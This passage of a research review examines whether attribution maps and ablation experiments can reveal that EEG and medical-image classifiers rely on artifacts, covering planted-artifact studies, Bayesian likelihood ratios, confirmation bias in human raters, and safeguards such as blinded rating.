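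This is good evidence that the maps contain information about reliance on an artifact. It's less helpful to someone with one classifier and no particular suspicion, because the reader needed 70 examples of networks known to rely on the same artifact. Whoever builds such a reader has to choose an artifact and plant it first, so the artifacts it detects are unknown only in the sense that they needn't appear in the images being inspected. The result is discouraging for people who inspect maps by eye, since even maps that contain nearly perfect evidence of an artifact may look unremarkable.

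### Partial reliance in chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more favourable conclusion about SHAP, which Adebayo and colleagues had not tested. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. The planted artifact was a hospital tag, a set of bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area at the bottom of the image. They added it to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart, in both the training and the test data. This range covers some of the partial reliance that Adebayo and colleagues' cut-offs leave out.

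The classifiers' test performance rose with the share of altered images and was almost perfect at 100%. An ordinary test would therefore have given the highest scores to the classifiers most affected by the artifact.

To score a map, Sun and colleagues took the 10% of pixels with the highest attributions and measured how much of the artifact they covered. They also compared the maps of each image with and without the artifact. SHAP did best among the five methods that explain an already trained network. Its results were excellent for the tag but weaker for the vertical lines, probably because this version of SHAP scores patches of neighbouring pixels, and a small tag fits inside a patch better than long thin lines do. Attri-Net, a classifier designed to compute its output from its own attribution maps, gave the most balanced results. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or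 not the training data contained the artifact.

Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net are suitable for finding false reliance on an artifact. They tested this under favourable conditions, since they knew where the artifact was and measured how well the attribution map covered that area. They also included only images where adding the artifact reversed the diagnosis, so they already knew it mattered in each one. They leave tests with human readers to future work.

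The selection of images also complicates the finding about guided backpropagation. Sun and colleagues expected a good method to ignore the artifact if no training image had contained it. But if adding a tag reverses a diagnosis, the classifier is responding to the tag, even if it was trained on images without tags, so a map that highlights the tag isn't necessarily wrong.

The experiments in these papers disagree less than the titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues also found that maps could highlight a visible artifact once the researcher knew to look for it, and Sun and colleagues didn't test cases where the researcher doesn't know about the artifact.

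### Simulated EEG

Experimenters can control what a network learns from EEG by simulating the recordings. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) placed artificial sources at known positions in a model head, computed the voltages these would produce at 62 electrodes, and added noise from other sources. The categories of recording differed in the shape and timing of a brief response, the frequency band of a burst, or whether the source was in the left or right half of the brain. The researchers then tested twelve attribution methods on a network trained to distinguish the categories.

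Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal measured how much of the attribution fell on the planted signal, and checked whether the map changed when they randomized the network's weights or trained it on random labels. DeepLift, which explains how the output differs from the output for a reference input, did best overall, closely followed by LRP. The plain gradient often located the signal well but gave very similar maps after randomization. In their survey of 33 EEG papers that explained their networks, the plain gradient was the most common method.

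The two results for the plain gradient are compatible because the planted signal was the only difference between the categories. A method could locate it just by highlighting distinctive bursts in the recording. Grad-CAM, which builds its map from the network's last convolutional layer, passed the randomization tests but blurred the timing of the signal because that layer has a coarser time resolution than the recording.

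*Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models* supports much of this ranking with three EEG datasets. DeepLift, LRP, integrated gradients and gradient times input did better than randomly generated maps, but the plain gradient and guided backpropagation did not under most conditions. Even the better methods gave inconsistent results for individual samples.

These results are a good reason to choose LRP or DeepLift over the plain gradient. But the simulated data contained only one signal for the network to learn and no competing artifact, so the simulation tested whether a map shows where the useful signal is. That is relevant to the first premise of the argument. Testing the fourth premise would require recordings that contain both a brain response and an artifact, and networks known to rely on one or the other.

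### Planted artifacts in time series

Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, added a spike to the first time point of every training sample in one of two categories, so a network could learn to separate the categories by either the spike or the original signal. They left the test data unchanged. In a dataset of hand movements, test accuracy fell from 90% to 49%, so the network had learned the spike instead of the movement. The spike had a clear effect in 24 of the 40 datasets they tried.

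They then looked for the spike using gradients alone. For each category $c$, they averaged the gradient of the network's error at each time point $t$ over all samples and took the absolute value, $\delta_{t,c}$. Their score is the share of the total that falls on the highest point:

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{\max_t \delta_{t,c}}{\sum_t \delta_{t,c}}$$

With a threshold of 0.15, the score flagged 19 of the 24 affected datasets and none of the 24 original versions. One of the five it missed was the only EEG dataset, which concerned epilepsy. The spike raised that dataset's score from 0.041 to 0.072, still well below the threshold.

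Detecting 19 of 24 is impressive for a method that doesn't need to know where the spike is. However, the highest score from an unaltered dataset was 0.146, just below the threshold, so new datasets may well produce false alarms. The method also depends on the artifact being brief and occurring at the same moment in every sample. Blinks and muscle tension vary in timing and duration, which would spread the gradient over many time points and lower the score.

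Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, looked for artifacts without assuming a particular shape. They used three sets of medical images and one of twelve-lead electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They added one second of static noise to one lead in the recordings of some people with a thickened heart wall. They then used LRP to score the features inside the network for a whole dataset, grouped similar patterns and inspected the unusual ones, rather than reading maps one at a time.

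Pahde and colleagues found every artifact they considered, but no single technique found them all. Rulers in skin photographs, which often appear beside malignant moles, formed a clear group in the scores from inside the network but not in the ordinary attribution maps. The static noise in the electrocardiograms and a timestamp added to pictures of the gut did not clearly stand out as unusual. To find such artifacts, they recommend also examining the typical patterns behind the network's decisions, because relying on an artifact becomes the network's normal behaviour when the artifact is common enough.

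The same would apply to the driving study if the classifier recognised braking by something found only in the braking drive, such as a shifted cap. Most of the braking samples would contain that cue, so a search for unusual samples would probably miss it. Pahde and colleagues knew which artifacts to expect, so they could tell when a technique had missed an artifact and try a different one. Even after finding an unusual group of samples, they need an expert to decide whether it reflects an artifact or a rare but valid sign of disease.

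Experts will find this decision harder with EEG than with photographs, where anyone can recognise a ruler. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues built models to predict how pleasant people found a scene, and the most relevant electrodes were mostly near face and neck muscles. They could not say whether the models were detecting muscle activity, and they warn that reading relevance maps by eye is open to subjective bias.

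### Experiments from late 2026

Recent work on EEG has more tests with known answers, though some still use the expected physiology as the answer. *Towards Explainable Sleep Stage Classification using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram* (2026) compares five gradient-based methods on networks that classify sleep stages. It finds integrated gradients the most faithful, and treats agreement with the frequency bands that sleep specialists associate with each stage as confirmation. If a network relied on an artifact, a faithful method would do badly on this test of agreement, while a method that always highlighted the textbook bands would do well. The paper leaves tests with randomized networks to future work.

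*Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) has better ground truth because it evaluates networks that remove artifacts from EEG on recordings for which a clean version exists, so the artifact itself is known. On recordings with motion artifacts, the explanation score was about the same for untrained networks (0.64) as for trained ones (0.62), although the untrained networks were much worse at the task. The paper therefore advises establishing that a network does something worth explaining before looking at the explanation.

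Stable attributions can also be wrong. In *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) trained networks to estimate four properties of a simulated patch of cortex from seven features of its EEG. The networks also learned a weight for each feature, which researchers often interpret as its importance. The team then retrained the networks without each feature to measure how much accuracy fell. Over nine training runs, the rank correlation between the weights and the loss of accuracy averaged −0.61. Removing total signal power reduced accuracy the most by a wide margin, but it ranked last by weight.

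Results also vary between models. *EEG-Xplain* (2026) tested whether the stretches of EEG with the highest attributions also most affected a model's confidence. For one kind of abnormal EEG, the two rankings tended to agree for the foundation model BIOT but showed little relationship for LaBraM, the model in the hand-movement experiments. LRP had done well when Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues ranked LaBraM's channels for a different task. These comparisons are small, but they are a reason to repeat the check for each model and task.

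### Finding an artifact and ruling one out

The experiments support using attributions to investigate a suspected artifact. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing them on inputs that contain the artifact, for the category it predicts. Their normal networks often highlighted the tag too, so it makes sense to confirm a positive result by changing the artifact and checking whether the output changes as expected. If it does, the researcher has found a problem, however many other artifacts the method would have missed.

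The 19 detections in 24 datasets give a detection rate for a single spike at a fixed time, but they are little evidence of whether attributions would reveal eye movements or a drying electrode. Experimenters could test more kinds of artifact, but they can only plant those they have thought of, so these tests can't establish how well attributions reveal unsuspected ones.

An artifact could give the driving classifier a physiologically plausible SHAP ranking. Suppose Askari and colleagues added a weak 6 Hz oscillation to the frontal electrodes in every braking sample and retrained the classifier. If it learned to rely on the oscillation, a faithful ranking would give frontal theta power a high score, and the explanation about attention and workload would seem to fit. If the artifact were instead static noise at one electrode over the jaw, the ranking would probably look suspicious. A plausible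 ranking is therefore some evidence against the static noise, but none against the oscillation.

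## How much should a plausible attribution change one's mind?

How far a plausible attribution should shift someone's opinion depends on how much more often genuine classifiers produce one than artifact-using classifiers do.

### The likelihood ratio

For simplicity, suppose that a classifier relies either on genuine signal (G) or on an artifact (A), and let M stand for a plausible attribution map. Bayes's rule gives P(G | M) = P(M | G) P(G) / P(M), and the same formula holds for A. Dividing one by the other cancels P(M):

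$$\frac{P(G \mid M)}{P(A \mid M)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(M \mid G)}{P(M \mid A)}$$

The left side is the odds that the classifier is genuine, given the map. The right side is the odds before seeing the map, multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose, for illustration, that experts would find the attribution map plausible for 90% of genuine classifiers and 70% of those that use artifacts. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, so a plausible map would raise the probability that a classifier is genuine from 0.5 to 0.56. An implausible map would occur for 10% of genuine classifiers and 30% of artifact-using ones, so it would lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.25.

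| Plausible maps among genuine classifiers | Plausible maps among artifact-using classifiers | Probability of "genuine" after a plausible map | After an implausible map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 70% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

In the driving study, Askari and colleagues write that their SHAP results "confirm" that the model isn't merely exploiting artifacts. If confirming means raising the probability from 50% to 95%, the likelihood ratio has to be 19. If 90% of genuine classifiers have a plausible SHAP ranking, that ratio requires that fewer than one in 20 artifact-using classifiers have one too. A reader who thinks that eye movements and separate drives make an artifact likely, and so starts with a 20% probability that the classifier is genuine, should only move to 24% with the rates in the top row.

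In that row, an implausible map lowers the probability that the classifier is genuine by 0.25, while a plausible one raises it by only 0.06. Plausible maps are common for both kinds of classifier, so they do little to distinguish them, whereas implausible maps are three times as common for artifact-using classifiers. Even if every genuine classifier had a plausible map, the likelihood ratio for a plausible map would rise only to 1/0.7, which gives a probability of 0.59. An implausible map would then prove that the classifier used an artifact. In general, an implausible map is stronger evidence of artifact use than a plausible map is against it whenever the two rates of plausible maps add up to more than 100%.

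An implausible map is weaker evidence that a classifier exploits artifacts if genuine classifiers often have implausible maps too. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) asked 40 people questions about short texts and had them highlight the words that explained their answers. These highlights overlapped with a language model's attribution maps by only 21%. The questions were deliberately chosen so that the model got half of them wrong, so some of the mismatch may reflect its errors. If, for example, experts found only 60% of genuine classifiers' maps plausible, and 50% of the others', an implausible map would lower the probability that a classifier is genuine only from 0.50 to 0.44.

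### Loose expectations

How often an artifact-using classifier gets a plausible attribution depends heavily on what experts accept as plausible. Suppose experts expect a workload classifier to rely on theta and alpha, and an attribution method ranks the five EEG bands at random. Three of the ten possible pairs for the top two places (delta and beta, delta and gamma, beta and gamma) contain neither theta nor alpha, so at least one of the expected bands appears there 70% of the time. Both appear only 10% of the time.

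Accepting either band is therefore a much weaker test than requiring both, but the stricter test is also harder for a genuine classifier to pass. If 60% of genuine classifiers had both bands ranked at the top, compared with 10% of random rankings, a pass would raise the probability that a classifier is genuine from 0.50 to 0.86, and a failure would lower it only to 0.31. Passing a strict test is thus stronger evidence that a classifier is genuine, while failing a loose test that genuine classifiers almost always pass is stronger evidence that it is not.

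People tend to loosen their expectations after seeing the results, because they can find some literature linking most bands to most mental states. Bashivan and colleagues, for example, included beta among their memory-related bands. If beta also counts as expected, 90% of random rankings have an expected band in the top two, and if gamma counts too, all of them do.

Random rankings are only a reference point, because real artifacts don't produce them. Static noise at high frequencies would put gamma first and fail the criterion more often than a random ranking would, whereas eye movements add power to theta and would pass more often. Still, a paper whose criterion would accept most random rankings has shown very little.

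### How confirmation bias gets in

*What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, cites the psychologist Raymond Nickerson's account of confirmation bias. People search for evidence, interpret it when it is ambiguous, and remember it in ways that favour what they already believe, mostly without intending to. A researcher who hopes to find physiology in an attribution map can do the same.

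One way is to choose which map to show. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) applied six attribution methods to a network that predicts a defendant's risk score from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. The researchers then showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and companies, most of whom had used such methods at work, and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 32% of cases, they said they chose an explanation because it fitted their intuition better. Of the 14 people who had met such disagreements in their own work, only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

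Publishing only the most plausible of several maps can make it nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose a single map looks plausible for 90% of genuine classifiers and 70% of artifact-using ones. If a researcher computes three independent maps, at least one will look plausible for 99.9% of genuine classifiers and 97.3% of artifact-using ones. A plausible published map then raises the probability that the classifier is genuine only from 0.50 to 0.51. If the single-map rates were 90% and 10%, the probability would rise to 0.79, instead of 0.90 without the selection. Maps of one classifier are rarely independent, so the real loss is probably smaller.

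Researchers can also select the final model to suit a predetermined hypothesis. *Advancements, challenges, and prospects of explainable AI in sleep disordered breathing*, a review of classifiers for physiological recordings, warns that explainable models are more susceptible to this than opaque ones. This makes sense, because developers can see which version fits their hypothesis.

The same thing can happen gradually if a researcher stops checking once a map looks right. The researcher responds to an odd map by looking for bugs, changing the baseline or retraining the model, but publishes a plausible one. Each check is reasonable, since an odd map may well come from a fault in the method, but checking only the odd maps is close to picking the most plausible of several. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, cites the reverse case, in which AI experts looking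 for faults in a model stopped after a few examples had shown them one apparent problem. Someone who stops there could easily miss a second artifact.

A list of 25 features will usually include some that nobody expected, and researchers can easily explain these away, for example by attributing beta power to alertness or a temporal electrode to residual noise. Askari and colleagues describe skin conductance both as slow to respond and as sensitive to sudden arousal. Each account could be right, but a researcher who is free to use both will find few results that count against a physiological explanation.

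Finally, researchers may come up with an explanation only after seeing the map. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers on programs that learn to play games by trial and error. They found 46 claims, in 11 papers, that used attribution maps of the screen as evidence about a program's behaviour. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the program had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

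Atrey and colleagues then tested the popular claim that programs playing Breakout learn to aim for tunnels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out a wall of bricks, and programs sometimes open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. A map that highlights the tunnel seems to support the claim. If the program is aiming for the tunnel, the highlighting should move when the tunnel does. But when the researchers mirrored the bricks, the highlighting did not follow the tunnel in the same way, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle. The program may still recognise tunnels in the places where it usually made them, but that is a narrower skill than the map had suggested.

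### Experiments with people

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people expect an AI to decide as they would, and interpret an attribution map by comparing it with the explanation they would have given. In a preregistered experiment with image classifiers, a mathematical version of this theory matched participants' predictions of what the AI would do. If the theory is right, readers will judge a map's plausibility even if no one asks them to.

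In *HIVE* (2021), Kim, Meister and colleagues measured how well such judgements separate right predictions from wrong ones. They ran 19 studies with 950 online participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning. In one task, participants saw a photograph and a classifier's explanation of its prediction, but not the category's name, and rated their confidence that the prediction was right. Grad-CAM and BagNet explain predictions with heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to stored examples. The last two columns give likelihood ratios calculated from the published percentages. The first ratio is how much more often people believed right predictions than wrong ones, and the second is how much more often they doubted wrong predictions than right ones.

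| Explanation | Believed when right | Believed when wrong | Ratio for belief | Ratio for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 1.08 | 1.19 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 1.31 | 1.74 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 1.37 | 1.73 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Grad-CAM, everyday objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 1.28 | 1.53 |
| BagNet, everyday objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.02 | 1.05 |

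The ratios for belief are about as low as the illustrative 1.29, and doubt was more informative than belief in every row. These ratios concern whether a single prediction was right, so they don't estimate how often experts would accept artifact-using EEG classifiers. Kim and colleagues attribute the high rates of belief to confirmation bias. That explanation may be too specific, because participants had no hypothesis of their own to defend and may simply have been inclined to agree.

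In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) tested confirmation bias more directly by first recording what people believed. They asked 153 German property experts how much the city, a balcony and the local share of Green voters add to or subtract from an apartment's price. The experts then priced eight apartments, some without help, some with an AI's predictions, and some with predictions and SHAP values. Afterwards they answered the questions again.

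Experts who had seen SHAP values changed their answers by an average of €299 per square metre, compared with €165 for those who had seen only predictions. Their beliefs moved about 50% closer to the SHAP values when the SHAP values had the same sign as their old beliefs than when the signs were opposite. This difference appeared only for beliefs the experts had held with confidence. Physiologists presumably have some confidence in frontal theta, so they may be prone to the same effect.

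In another experiment, 607 laypeople decided whether to lend money to strangers on the basis of ten personality traits and other characteristics. They initially gave the most weight to agreeableness, which the AI's explanations showed to be almost irrelevant. They relied on it less while the explanations were on the screen, but returned to their original weighting afterwards. Explanations that agreed with their existing beliefs had a lasting effect. People who already distrusted very competitive borrowers came to distrust them too much, and lent less successfully than people who had seen only the AI's predictions.

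Expectations can also lead people to trust a model they would otherwise reject. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) surveyed law students about a biased bail classifier. After seeing its actual rules, 9.1% of them trusted the classifier, but 88% did after seeing an explanation that listed the features they expected.

Experts working on familiar problems may be less prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews experiments on this bias. The clearest cases involved people with no stake in the task, such as online workers who judged whether criminals would reoffend. Experiments that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of the bias or none.

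This limits the experiments with online participants, but clinicians have also failed to act on implausible explanations. In a randomised study described by The Hospitalist, 226 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with AI predictions and explanations, and 231 had the predictions alone. Some of the AI models were systematically biased and reduced the clinicians' accuracy. The explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they did not help the clinicians recover that accuracy. Attributions may be better at revealing that a model relies on artifacts than at showing that it does not, but someone still has to notice that the highlighted features are implausible.

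Other clinical experiments have found that explanations have little effect of any kind. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of the studies it reviews as being at low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw attribution maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, explanations did not significantly change clinicians' trust in a model or their reliance on it. The clinicians' confidence rose, but perhaps only because they were doing the task for the third time.

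Most of these experiments test whether people can use an explanation to make a decision. A researcher who writes that a classifier has learned physiology is making a different judgement, usually with a stake in the answer and plenty of time to think. With more time, the researcher could check the claim more carefully or come up with a more persuasive argument for it.

### Prior knowledge is evidence too

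A defender of plausible attributions can reply that physiologists have good reasons to expect frontal theta to rise with workload, so this expectation should not be treated as a prejudice. If a new method contradicts decades of research, it is sensible to suspect the method first.

That is largely right, and it makes the results from the property experts harder to interpret. Bauer and colleagues argue that people who followed Bayes's rule would not give an explanation more weight because it agreed with them, but this assumes that people know how reliable the explanations are. Someone who is unsure can reasonably take a surprising explanation as a sign that the method is poor, and the more confident they were beforehand, the more they will doubt it. The experts' behaviour may therefore have been partly rational. The poor lending decisions in the other experiment are harder to defend this way.

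Prior knowledge enters this calculation through the starting odds. A well-established link between theta and workload raises them, because it means there is a real signal for the classifier to learn. If a researcher has good grounds to start at a probability of 0.9, a plausible map with a likelihood ratio of 1.29 raises it to 0.92. That confidence is justified, but nearly all of it comes from earlier research, and a paper should present it that way.

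It is a mistake to count the same knowledge twice, for example by trusting an attribution method because it highlights theta and then trusting the classifier because a trustworthy method highlights theta. The attribution was supposed to test whether the model tracks the phenomenon, but Oh and Jin point out that checking an explanation against outside knowledge supports it only if one already assumes that the model does.

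Prior knowledge also includes the effects of muscle activity, eye movements and time on task, which make classifiers that use artifacts more likely to have plausible maps. Anyone who cites the literature on theta and workload also has to accept the literature on theta and eye movements.

### Predictions, blinded ratings and full reporting

The simplest safeguard is to write down, before computing any attributions, which patterns would support the claim and which would count against it. Atrey and colleagues suggest a template that makes the claim testable by including a behaviour: if certain concepts stand out in the map, the model has learned a particular representation, which results in a particular behaviour.

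For the driving study, Askari and colleagues could have predicted that high skin conductance line length would push the output most strongly towards braking, and EMG asymmetry towards turning. If each feature favoured one of the four manoeuvres at random, both predictions would come true one time in 16. The list of disqualifying patterns might include a high score for gamma power over the jaw muscles. Fixing the attribution method, its settings and the number of features to inspect in advance would also help, since each leaves room for choice. The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect. Atrey and colleagues show that researchers rarely tested their explanations and that one popular explanation failed, but they don't compare researchers who made predictions in advance with those who didn't.

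Blinded rating would measure the two rates directly. Researchers would train some classifiers on data with a planted artifact and others on data without it, mix their maps with those of the classifier in question, and ask experts to rate each map without knowing its source. The ratio of the proportions rated plausible in the first two groups would estimate the likelihood ratio for those experts and that artifact. A precise estimate requires many maps. If experts rate 14 of 20 maps from artifact-trained classifiers as plausible, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 48% to 86%.

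Whether an attribution seems plausible also depends on who rates it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a layperson may be convinced by a technical explanation whose reasoning a doctor would see is flawed. For EEG, the raters should include someone who knows what muscle and eye activity look like, since an expert only in workload might mistake them for brain rhythms.

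Medical and computer vision researchers have already used parts of this design. For *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the links between features and their contributions in ten cases and showed the results to clinicians without telling them the explanations were faulty. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which participants predicted a classifier's output instead of rating its maps. In a task with wolves and huskies, the classifier was wrong on half of the examples, so people who relied on their own knowledge of the animals would do badly. The experiments also found that a control map highlighting whatever was visually conspicuous made people worse at predicting the classifier's output than no explanation at all.

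Showing several maps side by side may also help. Kim and colleagues gave participants four Grad-CAM maps of a bird and asked which belonged to the correct species. Participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier had been right and 26.4% when it had been wrong, compared with 25% by chance. Comparison seems to help when one of the maps is good, but it doesn't help when all of them are misleading.

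Researchers can also replace the human rater with a calculation. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks the regions of medical images by attribution for three models: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict a suspected attribute such as sex. It then compares the rankings numerically, so the method doesn't depend on cues that people can see. Like blinded rating, it requires someone to name a suspected shortcut first.

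Publishing every map, with its method, settings and random seed, prevents selective reporting. Suppose again that a researcher computes three independent maps with rates of 90% and 70%. If all three look plausible, the probability of "genuine" rises from 0.50 to 0.68, and if exactly one looks implausible, it falls to 0.36. A reader who saw only the best map could not tell these cases apart and would stay at 0.51. Extra maps help less when they share a weakness. For an artifact like the frontal 6 Hz oscillation, three plausible maps from faithful methods are no better than one.

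## What does removing features or signals show?

Ablation depends less on what experts expect to see than judgements of plausibility do, because researchers remove features or signals and measure how much performance changes. But "ablation" covers several kinds of experiment, which can give different results for the same classifier.

| What the researcher does | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
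| Masks a feature in the test data and leaves the model alone | Does this model need the feature? |
| Trains a new model without the feature | Is the same information available elsewhere? |
| Trains a new model on the feature alone | Is the feature enough? |
| Erases the feature from the model's internal representation | Does the model use what it has stored about the feature? |

The workload classifier described earlier uses only forehead muscle activity, in a dataset where people frown exactly when their theta power rises. If a researcher replaces the muscle values with random numbers at test time, the classifier's accuracy collapses. Doing the same to theta changes nothing, so masking correctly identifies what the classifier uses. But a classifier retrained without muscle activity is just as accurate, because it learns to use theta instead, and so is one trained on theta alone. Someone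 who ran only the retraining experiments would correctly conclude that theta is enough to predict the label in this dataset, but the original classifier would still be detecting frowns.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A masked recording is unlike any in the training data, so performance may fall because the mask disrupts the model rather than because the model relied on the masked content.

Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how large this effect can be for EEG foundation models. In one test, they gave each electrode a 50% chance of being dropped and set the voltages of the dropped electrodes to zero. Four of their models also accept recordings with fewer electrodes, so for these they could leave the same electrodes out altogether. Both versions remove the same information. The losses below are in percentage points of balanced accuracy, averaged over eight datasets:

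| Model | Electrodes set to zero | Electrodes left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BrainOmni | 12.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuroRVQ | 11.9 | 4.8 |
| LaBraM | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| REVE | 6.8 | 3.2 |

About four fifths of BrainOmni's loss came from the zeros. BrainOmni was among the models least affected by losing those electrodes, although a reader who saw only the first column would think it depended on them most.

Omitting electrodes instead of zeroing them doesn't always solve the problem. One of the sleep datasets has only two channels, and all four models fell to chance without the frontal one, whether it was zeroed or omitted. The models had always been trained on this task with both channels, so finding out whether the remaining channel contains enough information would require retraining them on it alone.

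### Redundant features

The second column of the table also shows that a model may lose little performance when about half of its electrodes are removed. Neighbouring electrodes record much the same activity, so the remaining ones can often compensate for the missing ones.

Steglich, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues (2026), in *Representational and Functional Robustness to Electrode Montages in EEG Foundation Models*, used retraining to distinguish whether removed electrodes were redundant from whether a classifier was unfamiliar with the remaining set. They trained simple linear classifiers on the internal representations of four foundation models, using either all the electrodes or a subset, to tell open from closed eyes and imagined left-hand from right-hand movements. When they trained and tested with the same electrodes, they found no clear difference in performance between large and small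 sets. When they trained with one set and tested with another, some classifiers did much worse. For REVE, the drop in performance depended on how they summarised the model's output. Classifiers using averages over ten scalp regions still performed well, while those using the model's own learned summary did worst of all.

Redundancy can easily hide an artifact. A glance to the side changes the voltage at many electrodes, so a classifier that detects glances may lose almost no accuracy when any one electrode is removed. A researcher who removes electrodes one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Removing a group of electrodes that pick up the same source is more informative, but it requires some idea of what the source is.

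### Expected regions and control regions

Širca and colleagues also compared ablation with attribution maps. They started with six foundation models and used the much smaller EEGNet as a baseline. Their ten datasets covered real and imagined movements, responses to rare visual targets, working memory, open and closed eyes, sleep stages and seizures. They tested every model on recordings from people who were not in its training data. One foundation model, BIOT, learned almost nothing on most tasks, so they dropped it from the later analyses.

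They drew maps for five datasets, using LRP for most models and gradient times input for the two where LRP was numerically unstable. The maps covered only trials a model classified correctly and with high confidence. Most maps highlighted the expected places, such as central electrodes for movement and the back of the head for visual targets. BrainOmni's maps were more diffuse.

For the ablation, Širca and colleagues chose an expected region for each task and a control region where they expected nothing relevant. For movement, the expected region was a band across the middle of the head from ear to ear. The control region combined the forehead with the middle of the back of the head. They zeroed one region at a time in the test data. Averaging their results over the five remaining foundation models and EEGNet gives these losses in percentage points:

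| Dataset | Expected region zeroed | Control region zeroed | Models that lost more from the control region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movement (High-Gamma) | 27.0 | 6.0 | 0 of 6 |
| Imagined movement (Korea University) | 8.0 | 3.8 | 1 of 6 |
| Visual targets (Korea University) | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0 of 6 |
| Movement (PhysioNet) | 6.7 | 7.2 | 3 of 6 |
| Imagined movement (PhysioNet) | 3.9 | 7.3 | 6 of 6 |

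In the first three datasets, ablation supports the maps. In the two from PhysioNet, a public archive, the models depended at least as much on the control region. Širca and colleagues attribute this to eye movements, which an earlier benchmark had reported in the same recordings. This is plausible because the control region includes the eight electrodes nearest the eyes. But it also includes electrodes over the visual cortex, and the researchers didn't zero the two groups separately, so the models may instead have detected the brain's response to something on the screen.

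They then left both datasets out of the attribution analysis. This makes sense if the aim is to compare maps with known physiology, but these were the most interesting cases. Maps that highlighted the forehead would have been evidence that attributions can reveal an artifact nobody had planted, while maps that highlighted the central electrodes would have shown that models can produce plausible attributions even when they rely heavily on something else. Leaving out the two datasets with the clearest signs of trouble also means that the agreement between maps and ablation is partly a result of selection.

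The ablation also depends on expectations, because someone has to choose the regions. For the task with open and closed eyes, Širca and colleagues included the forehead in the expected region partly because blinks appear there, so a model that detected only blinks could pass. For movement, the expected region includes six of the ten electrodes at the sides of the head that Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues had removed because they suspected an eye-movement artifact. A large drop in performance after zeroing the expected region shows that a model needs something recorded there, but not necessarily the rhythm of the motor cortex.

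The two tests also give different results for individual models. In the imagined-movement data from Korea University, the maps for NeuroRVQ, LaBraM and EEGNet showed some relevance at the front of the head, which Širca and colleagues consider a possible sign of eye movements. The maps for REVE and CBraMod did not. Yet CBraMod lost the most when they zeroed the control region (7.3 points), while EEGNet lost only 1.7. CBraMod may simply perform badly on zeroed inputs, since it lost 19.3 points on the open and closed eyes task whichever region they zeroed.

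For REVE and NeuroRVQ, the researchers also replaced the expected region's signals with filtered noise and redrew the maps. With visual targets, relevance stayed at the back of the head, although the central electrodes there now contained only noise. The maps may have been right, because neighbouring electrodes still recorded brain responses. But someone who checked only the general area of relevance could not have told that so much of the signal was gone.

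### Predicting workload from one region

Wong, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Region-Level EEG Contributions to Cognitive Workload Prediction*, trained several kinds of model on one scalp region at a time and ranked the regions by performance. They used five datasets of 17 to 48 people, with tasks ranging from the n-back to two hours of ordinary computer use. Participants' own workload ratings served as the labels. Models trained on frontal regions ranked best on average, ahead even of models that used every electrode.

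A classifier can perform better with a subset of electrodes than with the full set, even though the subset contains no more information, because extra features give a model more ways to overfit when there are few participants. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. Still, the frontal advantage was fairly consistent across tasks and equipment, and it agrees with the literature on frontal theta.

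The same result would also appear if the models were detecting eye or brow activity. The eyes are at the front of the head in every dataset, so consistency across datasets doesn't make a brain source more likely than an eye or brow source. Wong and colleagues describe only one artifact-removal step, a filter that keeps 0.5 to 45 Hz, and that range includes most of a blink's signal and much muscle activity. In one dataset, all four front electrodes sat on the forehead just above the eyes.

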